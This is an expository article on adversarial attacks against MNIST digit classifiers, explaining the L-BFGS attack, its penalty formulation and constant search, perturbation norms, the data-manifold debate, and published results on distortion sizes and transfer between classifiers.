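# Adversarial attacks on MNIST classifiers: L-BFGS, related gradient attacks, and the data manifold

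## MNIST, its classifiers and the idea of a data manifold

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, by computation, so that a classifier mislabels it even though its true label has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep neural networks, including ones trained on handwritten digits, are vulnerable to such changes. One of their networks misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary test digits, but it misclassified every training digit after they had computed and applied a faint alteration to each. They searched for the alterations with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, and the method is now called the L-BFGS attack. Later attacks achieve similar results with less computation by following the gradient of the network's error.

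Real digits take up a tiny part of the space of all possible images. Researchers usually picture that part as a curved surface, called the data manifold. They disagree about whether an adversarial digit has left the surface or has only moved to a badly classified spot on it, and none of these attacks shows which is true.

### The digits

MNIST, which Yann LeCun and Corinna Cortes published in 1998, is a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. The originals, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, were pure black and white and measured 128 by 128 pixels, according to *Normalized Compression Distance of Multisets with Applications* (2012). The MNIST versions measure 28 by 28 pixels, with grey levels from 0 to 255. Shrinking the images produced the greys by smoothing the edges of the strokes, and each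 digit's centre of mass is at the centre of the frame, as *Monge's Optimal Transport Distance for Image Classification* (2016) explains.

Szegedy and colleagues rescaled the grey levels to run from 0 to 1, as most later attack studies do. An image is then a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional cube. Every point in the cube is an image, but nearly all of them look like television static.

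MNIST is an easy classification problem. A program that labels each test digit by the nearest training digits, using Euclidean distance between pixel values, has an error rate of 3.12%. So this distance carries a good deal of information about which digit an image shows.

### The classifiers and their gradients

Softmax regression is the simplest classifier that these studies attack. It has one template w_k of 784 weights for each digit k and computes ten scores, z_k = w_k · x + b_k, where b_k is a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Szegedy and colleagues trained three such models, with test errors between 7.4% and 20%. The worst was trained with extreme weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

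A fully connected network puts layers of intermediate units between pixels and scores, and each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The network with 1.64% test error had two such layers of 100 units. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) used two layers of 256 units and reached 98% accuracy. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) examined a typical small one, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. The 2013 experiments on MNIST included no convolutional network, so the evidence on convolutional networks comes from later attacks.

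Training any of these models means reducing a loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p_y, where y is the correct digit. The loss is about 0.01 when the model gives the correct digit a probability of 99%, and 4.6 when it gives it 1%. During training the images stay fixed, and the gradient tells the optimiser how the loss responds to each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels instead. In softmax regression the result is

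∇ₓ loss = Σ_k p_k w_k − w_y,

which amounts to adding the templates of all ten digits, each in proportion to its current probability, and taking away the template of the right one. In a deeper network there is no such neat formula, but backpropagation, the layer-by-layer procedure that computes the weight gradients, reaches the pixels with one more step. Either way the attacker gets 784 numbers, one for each pixel. For a small perturbation r,

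loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + r · ∇ₓ loss,

so the gradient gives the direction in which a short step raises the loss fastest. The approximation is local, which is why many attacks take a short step, recompute the gradient and step again.

### How large a perturbation is

Three norms are common. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of r, the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Szegedy and colleagues used a fourth measure, the root mean square (RMS) change per pixel, √(Σ rᵢ² / 784). Since √784 is 28, the RMS change on MNIST is the L2 norm divided by 28.

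Their average distortion of 0.058 for the 1.64% network is therefore an L2 norm of 0.058 × 28 = 1.62. A change of that size could shift every pixel by about 15 of the 255 grey levels, or turn two pixels from black to white and a third most of the way. Risse and colleagues list 0.1 and 0.3 as the usual L-infinity limits for MNIST. A limit of 0.3 allows a much larger L2 norm, up to 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 if every pixel moves by the full 0.3.

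Whether 1.62 is small depends on how far apart the digits are. In a subset of 10,000 MNIST images, Risse and colleagues found that the smallest L2 distance between classes was 3.03 and the largest was 10.18. So 1.62 is about a sixth of the largest distance but more than half of the smallest. Some images therefore lie within 1.62 of both digits in the closest pair, and no classifier could resist every perturbation of that length to both digits.

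The L-infinity distances from the same measurement range only from 0.88 to 1.00. Almost any two different digits have some pixel that is ink in one and blank in the other, so this distance is nearly the same for near pairs as for far ones. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* gives a similar reason for measuring the gap between classes in L2, even though its robustness tests use L-infinity.

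The experiments in that 2019 paper also showed that the gap does not fully explain why classifiers are more robust on some altered versions of MNIST than on others. The choice of norm still matters. In that subset, digits from different classes are at least 0.88 apart in L-infinity distance. This is more than twice the limit of 0.3, so no image lies within the limit of two digits from different classes, although the same limit permits changes with an L2 length of up to 8.4.

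### The manifold and its dimension

Random pixel values almost never form a digit. Real digits also form connected families, since slightly tilting a 7 or lengthening its bar produces another 7. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) cite both observations as support for the assumption that images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold, though they call this assumption "controversial".

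A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space up close, such as a curve (d = 1) or a sheet (d = 2). *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) defines its tangent space at a point as the d-dimensional linear space spanned by the velocities of smooth curves through that point. Gradually tilting a digit traces one such curve, whose velocity is a pattern of pixel changes that brightens one edge of the stroke and darkens the other. The normal directions are perpendicular to the tangent space and span a space of dimension 784 − d, which is the manifold's codimension. Any perturbation r is the sum of a tangent part r_T and a normal part r_N, with ‖r‖² = ‖r_T‖² + ‖r_N‖² in the L2 norm.

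Nobody knows d for MNIST. Pope and colleagues estimated it from distances between neighbouring images. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance t grows like tᵈ, so d can be estimated from how quickly the distance increases from the first neighbour to the second and later ones. They obtained 7 with three neighbours and 13 with twenty. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) still gives that range. It also mentions work with autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and rebuild it, in which 5 to 10 numbers per digit are enough.

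Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) got much higher values in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. They made many copies of a digit, added a little random noise to each, and collected the model's corrections. Near the manifold, these corrections point almost straight back to it, along normal directions. The number of independent directions among them is the codimension, and subtracting it from 784 gives d. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods on the digit 1 alone.

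| Method | Images | Estimated dimension | Codimension | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour distances | All digits | 7 to 13 | 771 to 777 | Pope and colleagues |
| Local principal components | All digits | 38 | 746 | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| Diffusion model | Each digit separately | 66 (for 1) to 152 (for 9) | 632 to 718 | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| Diffusion model | Each digit separately | 66 (for 1) to 120 (for 2) | 664 to 718 | Kiani and colleagues |
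| Eight estimators | Digit 1 only | 7.9 to 84.7 | 699 to 776 | *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* |
| Probabilistic principal components | All digits | 706 | 78 | Stanczuk and colleagues |

The two most extreme dimension estimates, 706 and 84.7, deserve little weight. The method that produced 706 looks for flat subspaces, and it assigned 98 dimensions to a winding one-dimensional curve. The method that produced 84.7 gave an estimate of 25.7 for a set of face images with three known degrees of freedom.

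The gap between 13 and 152 is harder to dismiss. Stanczuk and colleagues argue that the method based on neighbour distances underestimates dimension, and on artificial images with 100 true dimensions it returned only 34 to 40. But on the same kinds of image it returned about 14 to 16 when the true dimension was 20, and an undercount of that size would not explain the gap. Scale may explain part of the remaining difference. The neighbour-distance method compares digits that are some way apart, while the diffusion method examines the immediate surroundings of a single image, where small irregularities in a stroke's edge can count as separate dimensions. On any of these estimates except the 706, at least four-fifths of the dimensions of pixel space are normal to the manifold.

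### Where the idea fits badly

The estimates for separate digits are evidence against a single smooth surface, since a 1 appears to have far fewer degrees of freedom than a 2. Kiani and colleagues take this as a sign that real data may not obey one global bound on dimension. The number of degrees of freedom can plausibly change within a class too. Pen thickness looks like a natural coordinate, but once the stroke of a 9 is thick enough to fill in the loop, the loop's size can no longer vary.

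Scanning the digits and shrinking them to 28 pixels added small errors that have nothing to do with handwriting. These errors can point in any direction in pixel space, so real digits are better thought of as lying close to a manifold than exactly on it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) rely on the manifold picture in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, but grant that it "does not perfectly apply" to real data.

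People cannot read some MNIST digits. *Class maps for visualizing classification results* (2020) shows images labeled 3, including one that looks like a 7, one shaped like a heart and one that resembles a stain. A 7 with a very short bar and a 1 with a small flag can be the same drawing. When Shamir and colleagues confined an attack to directions along an estimated manifold and tried to turn a 7 into a 1, the perturbation shortened the bar. At some point along that path the image stops being a 7, but the pixel values don't determine where. An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified point that lies on the manifold and keeps its true label. This notion is a problem near such a crossing, because the true label is in doubt there.

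### Near the manifold or along it

Discussions of adversarial digits often run together how far they are from the manifold and which way they have moved. The distance has an upper bound that needs no experiment. The distance from a point to the manifold M is the distance to the nearest point of M. If the original image x lies on M, then x is one of the candidates, and so

distance(x + r, M) ≤ ‖r‖.

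If x is itself a small distance δ from the manifold, the bound becomes ‖r‖ + δ. The same bound holds for random noise of equal length, so adversarial examples lie close to the data because r is small, and we can't infer anything about the classifier from their closeness.

The direction of r relative to the manifold is the empirical question in dispute. A short step of length ‖r‖ in a normal direction ends at distance ‖r‖ from the manifold. A tangent step of the same length ends only about ‖r‖² / (2R) away, where R is the manifold's radius of curvature, because the manifold curves away from the tangent direction. If R were 10, a tangent step of length 1.62 would end about 0.13 from the manifold, about a twelfth as far as a normal step of that length.

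Ma and colleagues argue that an attacked image very likely lies outside the manifold because attacks can alter every pixel. This claim is strictly correct but weak, since almost any vector in 784 dimensions has some component normal to the manifold. A speck of dust on the scanner would also take a digit off the manifold. It is more informative to measure what share of the perturbation r is normal to the manifold and how much of the change in the classifier's answer that share produces.

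A random perturbation can also be mostly normal to the manifold, because the expected tangent share of its squared length is d/784, where d is the manifold's dimension. Shamir and colleagues, who modelled the MNIST manifold with 16 dimensions, note that a random vector should then be about √(784/16) = 7 times as long as its tangent part. With 152 dimensions, the ratio falls to 2.3. Showing that an attack favours normal directions therefore requires comparing it with random noise, and the uncertainty about d changes this baseline ratio by a factor of three.

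The manifold's position is also uncertain. Shamir and colleagues approximated it with an autoencoder that reproduced test digits with an average L2 error of 2.1, which is larger than a typical L-BFGS perturbation (1.62). They also report a mean squared error of 0.00003, but taken per pixel this would imply an L2 error of about 0.15, so the two figures cannot be on the same scale. If the 2.1 figure is right, the estimated surface is farther from the real digit than a typical adversarial example is.

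## How the L-BFGS attack works

Given an image x and a wrong label l, the L-BFGS attack searches for the nearest image that the classifier f labels l. On MNIST, the problem that Szegedy and colleagues set is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴.

The second condition is a box constraint, which keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1). If several perturbations tie for the shortest, any of them is a solution. The data manifold isn't part of this problem, so the perturbed image can lie on or off it.

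The attacker also has to choose l. An attacker who will accept any wrong label could solve the problem for all nine wrong digits and keep the shortest r. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, write the problem in this more general form and point out that this form is non-convex even for a linear classifier. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The images that a linear classifier labels 3 form a convex set, but the images it labels anything other than 7 do not, because a line between two of them can pass through images it labels 7.

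Tabacof and Valle picked l at random, since trying every label would take too much computation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The choice of label greatly affects the size of the perturbation, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed on MNIST with a different optimiser in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. With a cross-entropy loss, their average perturbation had an L2 norm of 2.46 for the easiest wrong label, 4.35 for a random one and 7.76 for the hardest.

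### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

An optimiser that follows gradients can't use the condition f(x + r) = l directly. The label is constant over whole regions of pixel space and jumps at the decision boundary, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replace the condition with the loss for the target label, which falls smoothly as the probability of l rises:

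minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴.

The constant c > 0 sets the price of length. If |r| is the L2 norm and no pixel is at its limit, the gradients of the two terms cancel at the solution:

c r / ‖r‖ = −∇ₓ loss(x + r, l).

So the perturbation r points exactly opposite to the gradient of the target loss at the adversarial image. The direction of that gradient therefore determines whether an L-BFGS perturbation runs along the data manifold or away from it.

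Carlini and Wagner restate the penalty with the squared norm. This doesn't change the solution to the original constrained problem, since the shortest r also has the smallest square, but it does change which r corresponds to a given c in the penalised problem. Squaring also removes the plain norm's kink at r = 0, the natural place to start the search, which matters because L-BFGS is designed for smooth functions.

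Szegedy and colleagues say that the penalty method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The lowest loss that a perturbation of length t can reach, plotted against t, forms a curve that falls as t grows. Minimising the penalised sum amounts to finding where a line of slope −c touches this curve from below. If the loss is convex, the curve is convex too, and every point on it has a line that touches it from below. For a deep network, the curve can have a hump that no such line touches. As c falls, the solution then jumps across the hump, and if the shortest successful perturbation lies in between, no value of c produces it. The optimiser can also introduce error by settling in a local minimum.

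With more than two classes, even the convex case isn't quite exact. Softmax regression has a convex loss, but −log p_l depends on the scores of all ten digits, while the predicted label changes to l as soon as l has the highest score. The perturbation of a given length that lowers the loss most will therefore partly lower the scores of digits that were already behind.

### A worked example with two classes

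Take a classifier with a single score, g(x) = w · x + b, that answers 7 when the score is positive and 1 when it is negative. Suppose that some image of a 7 has a score of 2, its margin, and that the weight vector w has an L2 norm of 4. A perturbation changes the score by w · r, so the attacker needs w · r = −2. For a given length, w · r is most negative when r points directly against w, where it equals −‖w‖‖r‖. The shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is therefore

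r = −2w / ‖w‖² = −w/8, with ‖r‖ = 2/4 = 0.5.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that this is the formula for the distance from a point to a line. The RMS distortion is 0.5/28 = 0.018, or less than 5 of the 255 grey levels. The perturbation is a faint negative of the template w.

A random perturbation of the same length typically changes the score by just 4 × 0.5/28, or about 0.07, because only one of its 784 independent components lies along w. It would have to be 28 times as long, with an RMS distortion of 0.5, to typically change the score by 2.

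### How L-BFGS finds the minimum

An attacker can calculate an adversarial perturbation for a linear classifier directly from a formula, but needs an optimiser to search for one for a neural network. Plain gradient descent follows the steepest downhill direction, which makes it very slow where the function is steep in one direction and shallow in another. Newton's method corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With 784 pixels, the Hessian has 784² = 614,656 entries, which take a lot of computation. BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates the inverse Hessian from gradients alone, and L-BFGS is its limited-memory version.

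For example, with one variable, if a step of 0.1 changes the slope from −4 to −3, the curvature is about 1/0.1 = 10. At that rate the slope will reach zero after a further 3/10 = 0.3, so 0.3 is a sensible next step.

With 784 variables, each step gives this information along one direction only. L-BFGS stores it as a pair of vectors: the step s and the resulting change in the gradient, y. The iteration that Liu and Nocedal, in *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization*, describe runs as follows:

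1. Multiply the gradient g by the current estimate H of the inverse Hessian and reverse the sign. The result is the search direction, d = −Hg.
2. Take the full step d if the function falls far enough and the downhill slope along d flattens enough. Otherwise try other step lengths until one meets these two requirements, the Wolfe conditions.
3. Compute the gradient at the new point and store the new pair (s, y). If the memory is full, delete the oldest pair.
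4. Update H by applying the stored pairs to a simple starting matrix, and go back to the first step.

Each pair changes the estimate according to

H_new = VᵀHV + ρssᵀ, where ρ = 1/(yᵀs) and V = I − ρysᵀ,

and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying out shows that Vy = 0 and therefore H_new y = s. In other words, the new estimate converts the latest change in the gradient back into the step that caused it, which is what the true inverse Hessian does when the curvature is constant. The flattening requirement in the second step guarantees that yᵀs is positive, and this keeps the next direction pointing downhill.

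The program computes the product Hg from the stored vectors without writing H out in full. With 15 pairs it stores 2 × 15 × 784 = 23,520 numbers, about 1/26 of the 614,656 in the full matrix. A modern computer can easily store the full matrix for MNIST, so the saving is hardly necessary there, but it matters for photographs. Tabacof and Valle also attacked an ImageNet network with 146,523 input values. For that network, the full matrix would have 21 billion entries, while 15 pairs take up 4.4 million numbers.

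### Keeping pixels in range

Plain L-BFGS can push a pixel below 0 (black) or above 1 (white), so the attack uses a box-constrained version, L-BFGS-B, which Byrd, Lu and Nocedal describe in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*. Each iteration first builds a quadratic model of the function from the current gradient and the stored pairs. The algorithm then follows the gradient downhill from the current image, holding each pixel fixed once it reaches 0 or 1 while the others keep changing. This path ends at the first point where the model stops decreasing.

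Any pixel at a limit at this point stays fixed for the rest of the iteration. The algorithm then minimises the model over the remaining pixels, and cuts the move short if it would take one of them out of range. Because the model is only an approximation, a line search finally shortens the step until the true function falls enough.

The pixel limits restrict the attacker considerably on MNIST because most background pixels are exactly 0, so the attacker can brighten them but not darken them. Suppose that in the two-class example half of ‖w‖² belongs to pixels that the ideal perturbation would push out of range. The usable weights then have a norm of √8 = 2.83, and the shortest perturbation grows from 0.5 to 2/2.83 = 0.71, which is an RMS distortion of 0.025.

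### Which way to move the constant

The steps above solve the penalised problem for one value of c, and the attacker has to repeat them for others. Szegedy and colleagues describe a line search, separate from those inside the optimiser, for the "minimum c > 0" at which the perturbed image gets the label l. Taken literally, this is backwards. Since c multiplies the length of r, a smaller c penalises length less and gives a longer perturbation. The shortest successful perturbation comes from the largest c that still succeeds.

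The two-class example shows the size of the effect. For a perturbation of length t pointing directly against w, the penalised sum is

ct + log(1 + exp(2 − 4t)).

The optimiser stops where the derivative of the objective is zero, which happens when the target label has a probability of 1 − c/4. If c is above 3.52, the optimiser doesn't move.

| c | L2 norm of r | RMS distortion | Probability of the target label | Outcome |
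| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | Fails |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.008 | 0.25 | Fails |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.50 | On the decision boundary |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.028 | 0.75 | Succeeds |
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 0.051 | 0.975 | Succeeds |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.071 | 0.9975 | Succeeds |

Every positive c below 2 succeeds, so there is no smallest c that works. At c = 0.01 the perturbation is four times as long as necessary, and without pixel limits it would keep growing as c approached 0. The wording is probably a mistake, since Szegedy and colleagues report small distortions, which a search for tiny values of c would be unlikely to produce.

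Wiyatno and colleagues repeat the problem in another form. They also multiply the norm by c, but describe raising c until the attack succeeds. In the table, raising c from 1 to 3 turns a success into a failure. Carlini and Wagner's restatement is sound. They describe searching, by bisection or any other one-dimensional method, for the c that gives an adversarial example at the minimum distance, and they don't say that c should be small.

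In their own attack, Carlini and Wagner multiply the loss, rather than |r|, by a constant C. Dividing c|r| + loss by c gives |r| + (1/c) loss, which has the same solution, so the two forms are equivalent with C = 1/c. The largest successful c corresponds to the smallest successful C, so "minimum" is the right word for C.

### Tabacof and Valle's search

Tabacof and Valle also put their constant C on the loss, for which they use the cross-entropy. At C = 0 only the length of r counts, so the optimiser returns r = 0 and the attack fails. This gives them a lower limit that is certain to fail. Their algorithm finds an upper limit that succeeds and then narrows the gap:

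1. Start with C equal to a small number ε. Double C and run L-BFGS-B, and repeat until the classifier's top label is l.
2. Set the lower limit to 0 and the upper limit to the C that has just succeeded.
3. Run L-BFGS-B with C halfway between the limits. If the attack succeeds, save the perturbation and lower the upper limit to this C. If it fails, raise the lower limit to this C.
4. Repeat the third step until the limits are less than ε apart, then return the last perturbation saved.

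L-BFGS-B stores 15 pairs and runs for at most 150 iterations at a time. During the search for C, each run starts from the perturbation the previous run found. This warm start saves iterations because a small change in C usually moves the solution only a little.

In the two-class example the threshold is C = 1/2. With ε = 0.03, the doubling stage tries 0.06, 0.12, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.96, and only the last succeeds. Bisection then tries 0.48, 0.72, 0.60, 0.54, 0.51 and 0.495. The final value fails, so the algorithm returns the perturbation for C = 0.51, whose L2 norm of 0.51 is 2% above the minimum. One of the eleven runs is redundant because the algorithm resets the lower limit to 0 after the doubling stage, which makes bisection start by repeating 0.48.

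An image produced this way is only just misclassified. Here its score is −0.04, and the target label has a probability of 51%. Image files store grey levels as whole numbers, and Carlini and Wagner note that rounding to them slightly degrades an adversarial example. Rounding would typically change the score here by about 0.005, too little to restore the correct label.

Bisection assumes that the attack fails for every C below some threshold and succeeds for every C above it. With a deep network this may not hold, and the smallest successful C may not give the shortest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tested the rule of choosing the smallest successful constant on MNIST, using their own attack. Constants below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while constants above 1 always did but gave longer perturbations. The smallest successful constant gave a perturbation within 5% of the shortest for any constant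 in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. They used a different loss and optimiser, so these figures are only a rough guide to the error in L-BFGS results.

The cross-entropy loss also makes the perturbations somewhat longer. When Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, it succeeded on every MNIST image they tried, with perturbations about a quarter longer than those from the best loss. They call it the worst of the seven, although three of the others failed on many images. An L-BFGS distortion is therefore best read as an upper bound on the distance to the target label's region, and a stronger attack may find a closer point.

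### The cost of many runs

Each iteration needs at least one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as training on one image once. Eleven runs of up to 150 iterations add up to at most 1,650 iterations for one image and one target label. At that rate, attacking all 60,000 training digits would take about as much computation as 1,650 passes through the training set. Warm starts and early convergence reduce this, but trying all nine wrong labels multiplies it by nine.

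The L-BFGS attack is practical for an attacker with a few hundred images. Training a network on its own adversarial examples takes much more computation, because the weights change during training and the old examples go out of date. Szegedy and colleagues limited the work by keeping a pool of adversarial examples, mixing it into the training set and continually replacing a random part of it with new ones.

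In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) judged that training on L-BFGS adversarial examples had not been practical, because it required a computationally demanding constrained optimisation inside the training loop. They said this was partly why nobody had shown that such training could improve on dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) on a leading benchmark. Their own attack needs a single gradient computation per image.

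## What the L-BFGS attack found on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues attacked six MNIST classifiers. Three were softmax regressions that differed only in λ, the strength of their weight decay. Two were networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units. The sixth had one hidden layer of 400 units, which they trained as an autoencoder and then froze before fitting a softmax classifier to its outputs. For each model, they measured the average distortion that reduced its accuracy on the training digits to 0%.

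| Classifier | Training error | Test error | RMS distortion | L2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, λ = 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 |
| Softmax, λ = 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.80 |
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 3.92 |
| Network, 100-100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 |
| Network, 200-200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 |
| Autoencoder, 400 units | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 |

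The attack works on linear models as well as on networks, so a classifier doesn't have to be deep to be vulnerable. Fooling the least accurate model took the largest perturbations, more than twice the size of those for the two sigmoid networks.

Its small weights can't fully explain this, because halving every weight and constant in a linear classifier halves both the margin and ‖w‖, leaving the distance to the boundary unchanged. Weight decay must also have changed the direction of the templates. When λ is very large, each template tends towards the average image of its digit minus the average image of all digits. A classifier like this makes little use of the finer pixel patterns that help the other models separate similar digits, and an attacker can probably change those patterns with the least distortion.

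The figure of 0.14 also needs careful interpretation. That model already mislabels a fifth of the training digits, and Szegedy and colleagues don't say whether the average counts these as zero distortion, or how they chose the target labels. An L2 norm of 3.92 is also longer than the shortest distance between digits of different classes that Risse and colleagues measured (3.03), so a few of the altered digits may really have changed class.

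### Repeats on other networks

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repeated the attack on four MNIST classifiers, including a convolutional network. This network had a test error of 0.90%, and it mislabelled every digit after an average distortion of 0.095. Two fully connected networks of the same sizes as before, but with rectified linear units, needed 0.084 and 0.087, and an autoencoder model needed 0.098. (The formula they print for distortion has no square root, but the values are presumably RMS.)

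These distortions are larger than those of Szegedy and colleagues, but this doesn't show that the networks were more robust, because Gu and Rigazio saved time by using one constant c for all the digits. They chose c so that the attack succeeded on at least 99% of them. A c low enough to work on the digits that are hardest to attack gives the others a larger perturbation than necessary.

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) ran the L-BFGS attack on two more MNIST networks. The L2 norm of r was 12% of the image's norm for a fully connected network with 1.7% test error and 25% for a convolutional one with 1%. A digit's norm is typically about 9, so r had an L2 norm of roughly 1.1 and 2.3 respectively. DeepFool, their own attack, found somewhat shorter perturbations, 11% and 20%, which confirms that L-BFGS distances are upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that works.

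### Compared with random noise

Szegedy and colleagues also distorted digits with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every pixel. At a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, the digits are hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. This noise is about 17 times as large as the average perturbation that makes the 100-100 network misclassify a digit.

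Much of this tolerance comes from the image having 784 dimensions, because the noise typically moves it by only about 1 along any one direction. If a digit lay 1.62 from a flat decision boundary, the noise would push it across about 5% of the time. The observed error of 49% is much higher, perhaps because a digit has boundaries with nine other digits, and because many digits lie closer to a boundary than the average. So the classifiers don't tolerate noise unusually well. But the boundary is surprisingly close, since the digits are much farther than 1.62 from each other.

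A model can also resist attacks but handle noise poorly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes an MNIST model that resists small L-infinity perturbations, apparently by turning each pixel fully black or white. It did worse on noisy digits than an ordinarily trained model.

### How the altered digits look

At a distortion of about 0.06, the digits are still easy to read. Faint grey patterns appear over the strokes and the background, but they form no outline that a person would recognise as the target digit. The limits on pixel values partly explain this appearance.

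Tabacof and Valle saw a faint "erasing-and-rewriting" effect when they plotted the perturbations on their own: parts of the old digit fade and parts of another appear. For softmax regression this follows from the gradient. Suppose that the original label y and the target l each have a probability of one half, as they nearly do at the boundary. The direction that lowers the target loss fastest is then

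−∇ₓ loss(x + r, l) = w_l − (w_l + w_y)/2 = (w_l − w_y)/2.

The attack therefore brightens pixels where the target digit's template has the larger weight and darkens them where the original digit's does. How much the perturbation looks like handwriting depends on the templates. Very strong weight decay makes them approach average digits, so the perturbation resembles one average digit minus another. When weight decay is weak, the templates contain a lot of fine detail that a pen would not produce.

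Tabacof and Valle also found that the perturbations had an average standard deviation of 18.3 grey levels for softmax regression and 23.0 for a convolutional network, or RMS distortions of about 0.07 and 0.09. They report mean changes of about 30 grey levels, but these probably come from undoing the standardisation of the inputs, since they are close to the average brightness of an MNIST pixel (33). The distributions had heavy tails, with an excess kurtosis of 7.8 for softmax regression and 17.6 for the convolutional network, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. So the attack changes most pixels very little and a few by a lot, especially for the convolutional network.

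Blurring the digits makes the attack less effective. When Gu and Rigazio applied a Gaussian blur with a 5-pixel kernel, the error on attacked digits fell from 99.9% to 43.5% for their 100-100 network and from 100% to 53.8% for the convolutional one. The error on clean digits rose only from 1.8% to 2.6% and from 0.9% to 1.2%, respectively. They concluded that the perturbations consist mostly of high frequencies, meaning patterns that change from one pixel to the next.

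Pen strokes survive a light blur, so this suggests that some of the perturbation is unlike handwriting and therefore probably perpendicular to the data manifold. But around half of the attacked digits were still misclassified, so fine detail doesn't explain all of the errors. The recovery also overstates how much of the perturbation the blur removed, because weakening r slightly is enough to correct an image that is only just misclassified.

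### Transfer between classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues report that "a relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples also fool classifiers with a different architecture or weight decay. To test this, they altered training digits to fool each classifier, then gave those digits to the other five. The table shows each classifier's error rate, counting any wrong label as an error. The first row gives the error rate on unaltered training digits, which is the baseline for judging transfer.

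| Perturbation computed for | RMS | Softmax 0.0001 | Softmax 0.01 | Softmax 1 | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Softmax 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Softmax 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Softmax 1 | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
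| 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Some of the apparent transfer is error that the classifiers make without any attack. The softmax model with λ = 1 misclassifies 21.1% of the digits perturbed for the 100-100 network, but it also misclassifies 21.2% of the unperturbed training digits. Of the 30 pairs of different classifiers, 13 have a target whose error is more than 10 percentage points above its error without an attack. In nine of these 13, the perturbations were made for the softmax models with λ = 0.01 or λ = 1, which have the largest distortions. In three of the other four, the target is the softmax model with λ = 0.0001.

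Small differences in the table mean little. Almost all the percentages are multiples of 1/256, after rounding, so Szegedy and colleagues probably tested about 256 digits. The standard error for a rate near 20% would then be about 2.5 points. Sampling error would explain why noise of 0.1 appears to lower the error rates of two softmax models, from 21.2% to 18.3% and from 6.7% to 5.0%.

Perturbations made to fool the softmax model with λ = 0.01 also caused the 100-100 network to misclassify 35.9% of digits. Noise of the same size caused no errors in that network, and noise three times as large made it misclassify 5%. The direction of the perturbation must therefore matter to both classifiers.

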